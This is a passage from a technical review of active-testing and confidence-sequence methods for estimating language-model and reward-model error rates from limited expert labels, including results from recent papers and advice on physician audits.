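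The method imagines a gambler for every candidate value r of the pool risk. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the pool risk equals r. After draw m, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ_m × (L_m/(N q_m) − μ_m)

where μ_m is r minus the losses already found, divided by N. The gambler chooses the stake λ_m before seeing the label. (This λ is unrelated to the one in prediction-powered active testing.) If r is the true risk, the weighted loss has an expected value of μ_m and the game is fair. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 to one in 20. The auditor rejects every candidate whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining candidates form the 95% interval.

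With the candidate r = 0.10 and a constant stake of 1, the first error in the five-label example multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + (0.50 − 0.10), raising it to $1.40. The agreement on the second draw reduces it to $1.33, and the second error raises it to $1.93. The two errors then account for the entire candidate risk of 0.10, so μ is zero and the last two agreements leave the wealth unchanged. This is far below the level needed to reject the candidate, so 0.10 stays in the interval. Shekhar and colleagues also remove logically impossible values, which here limits the interval to between 0.10 and 0.85.

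### Why the weights need a limit

To reject a candidate that is too high, its gambler has to bet that the weighted losses will be small, which means choosing a negative stake. The stake must be small enough that even the largest possible weighted loss would not push the gambler's wealth below zero. If some item in the pool has a weight of 100, the stake can have a size of at most about 0.01, so the wealth grows very slowly even if the auditor never draws that item.

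The next table compares 95% intervals for the worked pool after 200 labels under the square-root rule. The intervals are calculated assuming that each gambler uses the best constant stake and that the draws match their expected frequencies. In the last column, the sample contains none of the 100 overlooked errors.

| Interval | Sound surrogate | 100 errors overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.2% to 9.4% | 3.8% to 7.8% |
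| Betting | 4.3% to 11.2% | 3.7% to 98% |

With a sound surrogate, the betting interval is about a third wider than the normal one, and the auditor would need about 340 labels to match the normal interval's width. In practice, the auditor has to learn the stakes from the labels, so the number needed is higher. When the surrogate has overlooked errors, the betting interval has almost no upper limit, which makes it useless as an estimate but fairly reflects what the auditor knows. If the auditor draws uniformly 10% of the time, no weight exceeds 10, and the upper limit falls to about 20% in audits that still find none of the overlooked errors.

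Simpler formulas give wider intervals. Shekhar and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the weighted losses. When tuned for 200 labels, it gives about ±10 points under uniform sampling and ±13 under the square-root rule, where the largest weight is 1.4. A second formula also uses the observed variance. In their simulations with 200 transactions, the betting intervals were narrower than those from either formula.

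Predictions can narrow the intervals too. Shekhar and colleagues sample in proportion to predicted misstatements only when every prediction is known to be within a fixed percentage of the truth. Predictions of a loss that is either 0 or 1 can't meet this condition, because a predicted risk of 2% is far from both values in relative terms. An auditor of a reward model therefore needs to set a minimum sampling probability. Predictions without a guarantee can still serve as control variates, with a coefficient learned from earlier draws. In a test on pools of 250 house sales with simulated misstatements, this reduced the number of checks, and the reduction was larger when the predictions' correlation with the truth was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

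### When stopping early saves labels

A confidence sequence is most useful when the auditor must answer a yes-or-no question. *RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences to audit elections. The auditors confirm the announced outcome as soon as every value in the interval implies that outcome, and they can keep sampling for extra assurance without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose a developer will use the reward model in the worked pool only if its error rate is below 15%. With a sound surrogate and the best constant stake, the upper limit would fall below 15% after about 80 labels on average. Stopping at 80 labels instead of 200 would save the physicians 60 hours at 30 minutes a pair. If the threshold were 8%, 200 labels would rarely be enough to bring the upper limit below it, and an ordinary interval from a fixed number of labels would give a more precise answer.

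Physicians can label outputs in small batches instead of one at a time. Shekhar and colleagues also describe a version that draws a batch, averages the gamblers' gains over it and updates their wealth once. The auditor can then decide after each batch whether to stop.

### What to fix before the first draw

Every guarantee above depends on decisions that the auditor could otherwise adjust after seeing some of the labels. The auditor should write down at least four of them in advance:

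- The selection rule. This means the whole procedure that turns the available data into probabilities, including the surrogate, the retraining schedule and any value of λ. The probabilities may respond to new labels, provided that the procedure for changing them is fixed.
- The probability floor. With a uniform share of 0.2 and 200 labels, no single error can add more than 2.5 points to the estimate. Raising the floor after an alarming draw can improve later draws, but the weight of the item already drawn must stay as it was.
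- The random seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers and therefore the draws. An auditor who can try several seeds can look for a sample that will flatter the model, even without seeing any labels. In the worked pool, picking the uniform sample with the fewest hard pairs out of 20 would lower the expected estimate from 6.8% to about 4.9%. It is safer to generate the seed publicly, for example with dice, once the selection rule is final. Anyone with the seed, the code and the labels can then reproduce the draws.
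- The stopping rule. The auditor should commit either to a fixed number of labels and an ordinary interval, or to a confidence sequence with a stated confidence level. If the physicians run out of time at 170 labels for reasons unrelated to the results, the auditor can still use the ordinary interval, after recalculating LURE's weights with M = 170.

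## What has been measured on language models

Most of the evidence on active testing so far comes from images, surveys and tables of numbers, but five papers from 2024 to 2026 apply it to language models. All five use existing labels rather than commissioning new ones from experts. The researchers take a benchmark with known answers, hide the labels, and reveal only those that the method selects. This lets them repeat an audit many times and compare each estimate with the true value.

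### A surrogate built from a prompt

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, avoids the heavy computation of retraining a large surrogate after every label by not training the surrogate at all. The surrogate's prompt contains an instruction, 50 labelled examples and the item to classify, and its output gives a probability for each possible label. Because the surrogate stays fixed, one pass over the pool gives every item a score, the expected cross-entropy of the audited model. A floor at a tenth of the uniform probability limits the weights, and LURE produces the estimate. Labelling the 50 examples would use up a quarter of the budget in the worked pool, unless the auditor already had suitable labels from an earlier project.

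The main tests covered four classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), sentiment in financial news (FPB), subjective versus objective sentences (Subj) and hate speech (HS). The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), all far less capable than current models. With Llama 2 as both surrogate and audited model, active testing reduced the median squared error by 32%, taking the median over datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels.

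The results differ greatly between the two audited models, which that figure does not show. The table gives the median squared error after 200 labels divided by that of uniform sampling, so a value below 1 is an improvement. It includes a fifth dataset, the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the prompts had room for only five examples. The audited models also had labelled examples in their prompts.

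| Dataset | 7B audited, 7B surrogate | 7B audited, 70B surrogate | 7B audited, Gemma surrogate | 70B audited, 7B surrogate | 70B audited, 70B surrogate | 70B audited, Gemma surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Subj | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| HS | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 2.26 | 1.00 |
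| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Active testing beat uniform sampling in all 15 audits of the 7B model but did worse in six of the 15 audits of the 70B model, which is more accurate on every dataset. Wrong labels in the dataset explain the worst result, on SST-2. The difference between the two models fits the earlier calculation for cross-entropy, in which a surrogate helps only if it can identify which confident answers are wrong.

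MMLU was the hardest test. The 7B surrogate answers only 42% of its questions correctly, and using it to audit the 70B model raised the median error by 31%. The smaller Gemma 3 4B lowered the error slightly, perhaps because a model from another family makes different mistakes. A 1B version of Gemma, which did no better than guessing on MMLU, gave about the same precision as uniform sampling. The paper describes these failures as graceful, which is fair for the 1B surrogate but understates the increase in error with the 7B one.

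The selection scores normally require the audited model's prediction on every item. The team also tried scoring items by the surrogate's own entropy, so that the audited model had to process only the selected items. Selection still worked well when the 7B model guided an audit of the 70B model. This variant is useful when the audited model is expensive to run. Running a reward model on 10,000 pairs costs very little compared with physicians' time, so an auditor has no reason to go without its predictions.

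ASE, whose estimate never changes when the surrogate is fixed, gave strong results for the 70B model on hate speech but was otherwise significantly worse than LURE.

### Entropy over words and over meanings

These classification tasks have one-word answers. A model's uncertainty is harder to measure when it writes a longer answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* first extended the LURE method by averaging the surrogate's entropy over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. With 100 labels, this did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. One problem is that token entropy is high whenever there are many ways to phrase the same answer. Another is that modern models are overconfident, so most of their entropies fall in a narrow, low range.

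Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and answers with the same meaning form one group. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven answers mean pneumonia and three mean bronchitis, the semantic entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero. Grouping is easy in these benchmarks because every answer reduces to a fixed option.

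Replacing token entropy with semantic entropy did not help LURE either. The paper concludes that importance weighting is at fault because it magnifies every mismatch between the surrogate and the audited model. The worked pool suggests a narrower explanation, which is that many pairs with zero measured entropy still contain disagreements. Suppose a surrogate compares each pair ten times, and its minority answer comes up 2% of the time on easy pairs and 50% of the time on hard ones. By chance, all ten answers agree on 82% of the easy pairs, which then have zero entropy but still contain 147 of the 680 disagreements. If the auditor samples in proportion to entropy with no floor, the sample never includes these pairs, and the estimate averages 5.3% instead of the true 6.8%. A floor at a tenth of the uniform probability removes the bias, but the variance is then 2.6 times that of uniform sampling.

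The ten answers are still useful if the auditor converts them into sampling probabilities differently. The pairs with zero entropy have a disagreement rate of 2%, and the rest have a rate of 20%. Sampling in proportion to the square roots of those rates, with the same importance weights, needs 142 labels to match 200 uniformly sampled ones. The problem in this example comes from assuming that zero entropy means almost no risk. The paper reports that many questions had zero semantic entropy but mentions no floor for its LURE baselines, so its experiments do not show that a well-designed LURE audit would fail.

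### Neyman allocation

The paper's own method avoids weights on individual items. It sorts the pool into groups, or strata, and samples uniformly within each. If stratum h contains N_h items and experts label m_h of them, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/N) × Σ_h N_h × (average loss of the labelled items in h)

It is unbiased for any strata and any allocation fixed before the draws, provided that every stratum gets at least one label. Apart from a small correction for the share of the pool already labelled, its variance is

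Var(R̂) = (1/N²) × Σ_h N_h² S_h²/m_h

where S_h is the standard deviation of the loss within the stratum. The best allocation makes m_h proportional to N_h S_h, a result that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934. Large strata need more labels, and so do strata where the outcome is hard to predict.

For a loss of 0 or 1 with disagreement rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which in the worked pool is 0.14 for easy pairs and 0.5 for hard ones. Multiplying these by the group sizes gives 1,260 and 500, so the easy group gets 1,260/1,760 of the 200 labels, or 143, and the hard group gets 57. The table compares this allocation with others.

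| Allocation | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling without strata | about 180 | about 20 | 1.78 points |
| In proportion to size | 180 | 20 | 1.46 points |
| Neyman, if the auditor expects 10% disagreement on hard pairs | 162 | 38 | 1.28 points |
| Neyman, with the true rates | 143 | 57 | 1.24 points |

Stratification can work well even when the auditor guesses badly. In the third row, the guess for the hard pairs is five times too low, yet the standard error is only 3% above the lowest possible. Stratification also limits the effect of the 100 overlooked errors from the earlier example. They are in the easy group, where every pair has the same chance of selection, so finding one adds 0.6 points to the estimate instead of 50.

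An auditor does not know S_h in advance. *TS-Neyman* learns it from the labels as they arrive, while *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* estimates it from the surrogate. For each question, the team takes the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group, and averages these shares over the stratum to get p_h. The allocation is then

m_h ∝ N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

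The constant 0.75 prevents an overconfident surrogate from leaving a stratum with too few labels. Because the square root can never exceed 0.5, the labelling rate in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times the rate in the most certain one. With the true rates, this formula would assign 27 labels to the hard pairs in the worked pool and give a standard error of 1.36 points. By comparison, Liu and colleagues guarantee only two labels per bin, and their overconfident judge cut one bin from 25 labels to five.

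Questions with zero semantic entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size. Over 3,000 repetitions of each audit, the mean squared error with 70 labels was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The next table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same error.

| Benchmark | Pool | Surrogate | Audited model | Uniform labels | Stratified labels | Saving |
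|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic questions | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning questions | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench, questions about images | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

Another experiment on MMLU-Redux tested each part of the method, using a 2B surrogate for the 9B model and averaging over budgets of 50 to 800 labels. Dividing the outputs into strata and allocating labels in proportion to stratum size gave 91% of the mean squared error of uniform sampling. The allocation formula reduced this to 84%. An ideal allocation based on the true spreads reached 83%, so better estimates of the spread would gain almost nothing. Reducing the error much further would require strata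 that separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

The other design choices mattered less. Different ways of drawing the boundaries between strata gave 84 to 86%, and using two strata instead of five gave 88.5%. Any constant between 0.5 and 1 worked about equally well. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, because each ratio at a single budget has a standard error of about 3 points even after 3,000 repetitions. With 100 labels, the formula appeared to beat the ideal allocation by 5 points, which only chance or rounding could explain.

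### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) kept LURE but changed the questions. They were interested in healthcare, where labels from clinicians are expensive. The options differ between multiple-choice questions, so the model's uncertainty is hard to compare across them. Their method takes the model's second most likely option, has GPT-4o turn it into a statement, and asks the model whether the statement is true. The model's probabilities for true and false determine the score.

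The team audited Llama 3.1 8B on 500 biomedical research questions (PubMedQA), 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA) and 616 school science questions (AI2 ARC). They measured the squared error with 5 to 50% of the pool labeled and averaged ten runs. Sampling by the model's raw entropy was worse than uniform sampling overall, with 4.5 times the error on PubMedQA. The best rule reduced the error by 53% on PubMedQA and by a third on each of the other two datasets, or 40% overall.

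For a model that gives probability p to "true", the winning score is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This rule makes confident answers more likely to reach an expert, although the paper presents it as a way to give less weight to answers where the model is deceptively confident. The score is 0.69 when p is 50% and rises to 2.3 when p is 99%, while raw entropy starts at the same value and falls to 0.06. Because the new score never goes below 0.69, it acts as a built-in probability floor. This floor may explain the score's advantage better than the paper's account does.

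The result is promising but fragile. The winning rule was the best of nine, and its error at each budget is an average of ten squared errors, which is uncertain by about 45%. On the original PubMedQA questions, without conversion to statements, the rule's error was 81% higher than with uniform sampling, and the four other rules tried also did worse than uniform sampling. The estimates also appear to describe the model's risk on the true-or-false task, which is not quite what an auditor wants to know. On MedQA, for example, Llama's accuracy was 59% on the original questions and 64% on the statements.

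Another variant picked a cluster of similar questions at random, then used entropy to pick a question within it. Some questions again had a tiny probability of being picked, which led to extreme weights. On PubMedQA, the variant's weighted estimate had three times the error of a plain average of the same labels. The plain average did better because it ignored the weights, but this gave it an unknown bias.

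### Methods that give up random selection

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) records the activity of a middle layer of the audited model just before the model begins its answer, and groups questions with similar activity into clusters of equal size. As labels arrive, it estimates the spread of results in each cluster and selects more questions from clusters where the spread is large or still uncertain. Within a cluster, it picks the question that brings the confidence scores of the labelled questions closest to those of the whole cluster. The estimate is the average of the cluster results, weighted by cluster size.

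AcTracer was tested on five models and eight tasks, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It had the lowest median error over ten runs in 26 of 32 combinations. But the five competing methods did not include uniform sampling, so these results don't show how many labels AcTracer would save an auditor who now samples uniformly.

The choice within each cluster is deterministic, so a question's selection probability is unknown and no weight can correct for it. If the model's confidence poorly predicts its mistakes, the estimate can be wrong in the same direction in every run. Choosing at random within clusters would largely avoid this. On Llama 2 and its programming version, random choice had clearly higher error on four of the eight tasks and similar or lower error on the rest. The Phi-4 figures for this comparison are identical to those for an unrelated test of which layer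 to use, so at least one set must be wrong.

*Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found much less difference between methods. It tested eight selection strategies on 18 language datasets, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the strategies, including random sampling, performed about equally well. The paper's own strategy, which measures disagreement among the parts of a small neural network, was slightly ahead when few labels were available, but no strategy was best in every case.

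The paper also reports an error within 1 percentage point with up to 95% fewer labels, but it compares the method with much larger labelling efforts, not with a uniform sample of the same size. One of its datasets has 25,000 film reviews, which Claude classifies with 96% accuracy. A uniform sample of 400 reviews would estimate that accuracy with a standard error just under 1 percentage point, using 98% fewer labels than the full set.

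Purificato and colleagues divide each result by N times its selection probability and describe the estimate as unbiased. But this formula corrects for unequal probabilities in a random draw, and their procedure simply adds the highest-scoring items to the sample. They reject LURE because, by their calculation, it would give a perfect model an accuracy of 172% after 450 labels from a pool of 500. That calculation keeps the selection probability at 1/500 on every draw, although the pool shrinks each time. With the correct probabilities, every weight under uniform sampling is 1 and LURE gives exactly 100%.

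Their stopping rule has a related weakness. It ends the audit when the weighted and unweighted estimates differ by less than 1 point, which happened after 50 labels on the film reviews. Both estimates come from the same labels, so they can be close to each other and still be wrong. Under uniform sampling, for example, they would agree after the first label, and the audit would end there.

| Paper | Selection | Unbiased as run? | Compared with uniform sampling? | Error reported |
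|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* | Random, by expected loss | Yes | Yes | Median over runs |
| *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* | Random within strata | Yes | Yes | Mean of 3,000 runs |
| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Random, by confidence score | Yes, apparently for the true-or-false task | Yes | Mean of 10 runs |
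| Huang and colleagues | Deterministic within clusters | No | No | Median of 10 runs |
| Purificato and colleagues | Highest scores first | No | Yes | Mean of 10 runs |

### Why the findings differ

LURE cut the error by a third in one of these papers and failed in another. In yet another, it succeeded only after a language model had rewritten the questions. The papers differ in many ways, but three explanations for the mixed results are worth checking.

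The choice of loss might explain why the results differ. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* estimated cross-entropy, while the paper on Neyman allocation scored answers as right or wrong. Sampling in proportion to predicted error is useless for a loss of 0 or 1, but the baselines that failed used entropy instead. In the worked pool, sampling by exact entropy makes hard pairs seven times as likely to be drawn as easy ones. This gives 44% less variance than uniform sampling when the loss is 0 or 1, and 44% more when it is cross-entropy. The theory therefore predicts the opposite of the reported results, at least for a well-calibrated model. None of the papers changed only the loss, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

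Medians could also make LURE look better in one paper than in another, since rare failures barely affect them. This is plausible but untested, because neither paper reports both medians and means for the same runs. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the example with ten surrogate answers and a floor, the median squared error is also about twice that of uniform sampling.

The most direct evidence concerns the quality of the surrogate. For four classification datasets, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports how strongly the selection scores correlated with the audited model's true losses. In the seven cases with a correlation above 0.5, active testing reduced the median error after 200 labels by 25 to 68% compared with uniform sampling. In the nine cases with a lower correlation, the results ranged from a 45% reduction to more than double the error.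 When the 7B model guided an audit of the 70B model on Subj, the correlation was slightly negative and the error was 20% higher.

Even a good surrogate needs a sensible rule for turning its scores into probabilities. In the ten-answer example, the same information saves 29% of the labels under one rule and more than doubles the variance under another. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results fit this, as their best-performing score kept every probability well above zero while raw entropy did not. The stratified method is the easiest way for an auditor estimating an error rate to avoid this problem, and its measured savings so far are between 15 and 28%.

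## Auditing a reward model with domain experts

Unlike the language-model benchmarks, a physician audit of a reward model has no answer key. Physicians disagree with one another, and some response pairs take them much longer than others. The developer may also want to know more than the average error. But first, the auditor needs a way to guess where the reward model is wrong.

### Signals of where the reward model is wrong

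The easiest signal to compute is the margin, the difference between the reward model's two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0 predicts a 50% chance of disagreement and a margin of 3 predicts 5%. The square roots of these probabilities can serve as selection scores. But the probabilities predict disagreement with the people who supplied the training labels. If 95% of lay users prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose, a well-trained reward model scores it about 3 points higher than the alternative. The predicted chance of disagreement is then 5%, even if every physician would reject that answer.

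Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, trained from the same base model on the same data, whose scores for identical answers had an average variance above 4. Raw scores exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a constant to both answers' scores doesn't change which one ranks higher. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of the margins, the differences between the two answers' scores. Even that spread can be too narrow if the models share a pretraining run. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that such models agreed much more often than models pretrained separately, and concluded that varying only the later fine-tuning does not make an ensemble diverse enough.

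More copies do not solve this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits the error of judge j into e_j = c + u_j, where c is common to all the judges and u_j is specific to judge j. Disagreement depends only on the u_j, so the judges can give nearly the same score even when c is large. In *Wrong Together* (2026), which studied language models that simulate people's answers, 58% of the error variance was common to all the models.

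Disagreement among laypeople can point to ambiguous pairs. If only one person labelled each pair, the auditor has to predict where others would have disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares using the margin for this with training reward models that predict a variance as well as a mean. Neither method can find an answer that nearly all laypeople like and physicians reject, because laypeople hardly disagree about it.

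A language-model judge may have enough medical knowledge to catch such an answer, but its reliability varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 28 to 30% of the time. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) found that, on discharge notes, a judge agreed with individual physicians about which model did better only 46 to 58% of the time.

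Model judges also tend not to signal uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) let ten physicians and nine language models abstain when rating answers. The median physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer overall. Four of the five models that rated their own answers did so 8 to 16 points more generously than judges from other model families, so the judge should come from a different family than the model that wrote the answers.

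A judge is least useful when it also supplied the reward model's training labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a dataset in which a language model relabelled 155,577 human preference pairs and matched the original choice 68% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels would learn the language model's mistakes, and using the same language model as the judge could not reveal them.

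The best remedy is to train the surrogate on experts' ratings. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 93 physician-scored responses to just two cases, which raised its agreement with physicians on the hardest task from 46% to 61%. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), reward models trained on scientists' ratings predicted a biologist's preference 62 to 69% of the time, a higher rate than the agreement between peer reviewers. Such surrogates still make many mistakes, so some of the outputs that experts label must still be sampled uniformly.

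### What the studies cover so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used weighted selection to measure a reward model's error against expert labels. The closest work is on language-model judges.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* uses three judges to decide which items people should label. It samples uniformly until it has at least 30 labels, then selects items with probability proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the human label, subject to a minimum probability. On Chatbot Arena data, it needed about 870 human labels to produce a confidence sequence 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. The labels came from ordinary users, and the method estimated the average human preference.

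*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. The method draws 20 random subsets of the pool and calculates how closely the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the whole pool. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with labelling one random subset, and in a medical example it saved $1,042 of expert time. The method uses no weights and deliberately gives up an unbiased estimate. The stratified sample used for comparison took equal numbers of items from each score level, apparently without reweighting them, so the results do not show whether the method beats a well-designed weighted sample.

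Other papers choose items to label for different purposes. *AURA* (2026) picks informative comparisons for people to check while it learns when a judge is trustworthy. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a reward model only on items an ensemble is uncertain about. An auditor could not estimate the model's error rate from those labels, because items the ensemble was confident about could not be selected.

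### How often experts agree

So far, each pair in the worked pool has had one settled label, but real experts often disagree. Besides the three medical evaluations above, two others from 2026 measured this disagreement. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians made 50 clinical decisions involving conflicting values. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists judged 100 claims as supported by weather data, refuted by it, or neither.

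| Evaluation | What the experts judged | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | Quality of clinical reasoning, five tasks | 67 to 95% |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a medical answer is correct | 84% on average |
| Burn and colleagues | Which model wrote the better discharge note | 62 to 74% |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Value-laden clinical decisions | 38 to 82% |
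| *Zephyrus-R1* | Claims in weather reports | 48% for one pair of experts |

These figures mix several kinds of disagreement. Some of it is carelessness, which a second look would correct, and some comes from asking the wrong specialist. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a gastroenterologist marked 22 of 41 cases as "comparable", mostly cases outside that field, and agreement with the other two physicians rose sharply once the analysis left those cases out. Some disagreement is also about values, and further checking will not remove it.

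The auditor therefore has to decide what a label means before collecting any, because different definitions need different treatment. A label could represent the average physician's view or the majority view of a panel. If 30% of physicians reject the reward model's choice on a pair, the loss for that pair is 0.3 under the first definition and 0 under the second.

### A second opinion or a new pair

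Take the average physician first. Let μ_i be the expected loss on pair i over all the physicians who might judge it, and σ_i² the variance between them. If the auditor draws M pairs with replacement and collects k independent opinions on each, the variance of the estimate is

Var(R̂) = (1/M) × [(1/N²) × Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i²/k)/q_i − R²]

Labeling more pairs reduces the whole variance, but collecting more opinions on each pair reduces only the σ_i² part. So if the number of labels is fixed and every pair gets the same number of opinions k, k = 1 is always best.

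An exception arises when each pair has a set-up cost, such as preparing the patient's records. Let c_0 be that cost and c_1 the cost of one opinion. Write S_w for the part of the bracket due to physicians' disagreement when k = 1, and S_b for the rest. The best number of opinions is then

k = √[(c_0/c_1) × S_w/S_b]

If the auditor samples uniformly from the example pool, and the 2% and 50% rates are the chance that any one physician disagrees, then S_w/S_b ≈ 2. At that ratio, if preparing a pair takes two hours and each opinion takes 30 minutes, the auditor should collect about three opinions per pair.

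A second opinion can also be useful on particular pairs. On a pair with weight w, it reduces the variance of the estimate by about w²σ²/(2M²). A new pair reduces it by about V/M², where V is the variance of a single draw, so the second opinion helps more when w²σ² is greater than 2V. With uniform sampling in the worked example's pool, a second opinion on a hard pair reduces the variance about as much as two new pairs. Under the square-root rule, which already samples hard pairs more often, a new pair is always better. Pairs with very large weights are the main candidates for repeats. The decision to repeat must depend on the weight and not on the first physician's answer, or it will bias the estimate.

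### Slips that look like model errors

If the target is the majority view, a single opinion adds bias as well as variance. Suppose each physician departs from the settled label on a fraction α of pairs, independently of the other physicians and equally often on every pair. The expected estimate is then

α + (1 − 2α) × R

Two such physicians would disagree on a fraction 2α(1 − α) of the pairs. Philipp and colleagues' 84% agreement corresponds to α = 8.7%. In the worked pool, the estimate would average 14.3% instead of 6.8%, and a perfect reward model would appear wrong 8.7% of the time. Importance weights cannot correct this, because the losses they weight are wrong.

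Repeat labels do help here. The auditor can ask two physicians about every pair and a third only when they differ, much as Philipp and colleagues did for most of their questions. This takes an average of 2.16 labels per pair, so 200 labels cover 93 pairs instead of 200. But the bias falls from 7.5 points to 1.9, and the root mean squared error from 7.9 points to 3.5.

The alternative is to collect single labels and solve the formula for R. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction that lets the rates of missed errors and false alarms differ. If α were known exactly, single labels would give a standard error of 3.0 points. But each point of error in α moves the corrected estimate by about a point, and the auditor can learn α only from repeat labels. According to the same paper, experts' errors also distort the calibration of any judge that learns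 from their labels.

For numerical ratings, reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between answers. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Five clinicians rated answers for *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.109, and averaging all five raised it to 0.379. Reaching 0.9 would take 74 clinicians. For accuracy ratings in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, one rater had a reliability of 0.647 and five had 0.902. An auditor can use a small pilot with repeat ratings to find out whether reliability is low or high. Careless raters can cause low reliability, but it also occurs when the answers are all about equally good.

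### The mislabelled film reviews

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, active testing did badly on the film-review dataset SST-2 when a 70B model was both the surrogate and the audited model, because of wrong labels. The team found that 75% of the 45 sentences in the pool where the audited model's loss was above 5 had the wrong label, as did 67% of the 136 sentences with a loss above 3.

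The selection rule probably made the damage worse by avoiding these sentences. A loss of 5 means the model gave the recorded label a probability of 0.7%. If the surrogate gives the label a similar probability, the sentence is unlikely to be drawn, so its very large loss gets a large weight if it is drawn. The 7B surrogate was weaker but worked well on the same audit, perhaps because its predictions for these sentences were less confident.

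Removing the sentences with losses above 5 reduced the problem, and removing those above 3 eliminated it. This was a sensible way to diagnose the problem, but an auditor should not use it as a correction. About a third of the 136 sentences had correct labels, so the filter also removed real mistakes by the model. In an audit by physicians, a surprising disagreement on a heavily weighted pair may be a physician's slip or the audit's most important finding. The auditor should send every pair above a chosen weight to a second physician, including pairs where the first physician agreed with the reward model, because rechecking only the disagreements could lower the estimate but never raise it.

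### What to hide from the experts

The proof that weighting removes bias assumes that a pair's loss does not depend on its selection probability. Showing physicians the selection scores can break this assumption. A physician who knows a pair is "high risk" may look harder for faults or expect the reward model to be wrong. If this raised the disagreement rate on hard pairs from 50% to 60%, the estimate in the worked pool would average 7.8% instead of 6.8%, and the problem would not be visible in the weights.

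The auditor should therefore hide the selection scores, the reward model's preference and any judge's verdict from the physicians. The auditor should also present easy and hard pairs in random order and make repeats look like new pairs. Burn and colleagues hid which model had written each note, and Philipp and colleagues randomised the order of questions and had physicians work without discussion. With weighted selection, the auditor should also hide the share of hard pairs in the sample. Under the square-root rule, hard pairs make up 10% of the worked pool but 36% of the sample, and physicians who know this may come to expect errors.

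### Pairs that take longer to judge

A complicated case can take several times as long to label as a simple one. Let c_i be the time needed to label pair i, and suppose the auditor selects each pair independently with probability π_i. The expected total labelling time is Σ_i c_i π_i, and the part of the variance that depends on the probabilities is (1/N²) × Σ_i E[ℓ_i²]/π_i.

The argument is the same as for the root-mean-square rule, except that the auditor now moves money between pairs instead of probability. At the optimum, the reduction in variance per dollar, E[ℓ_i²]/(c_i π_i²), is equal for all pairs, which gives

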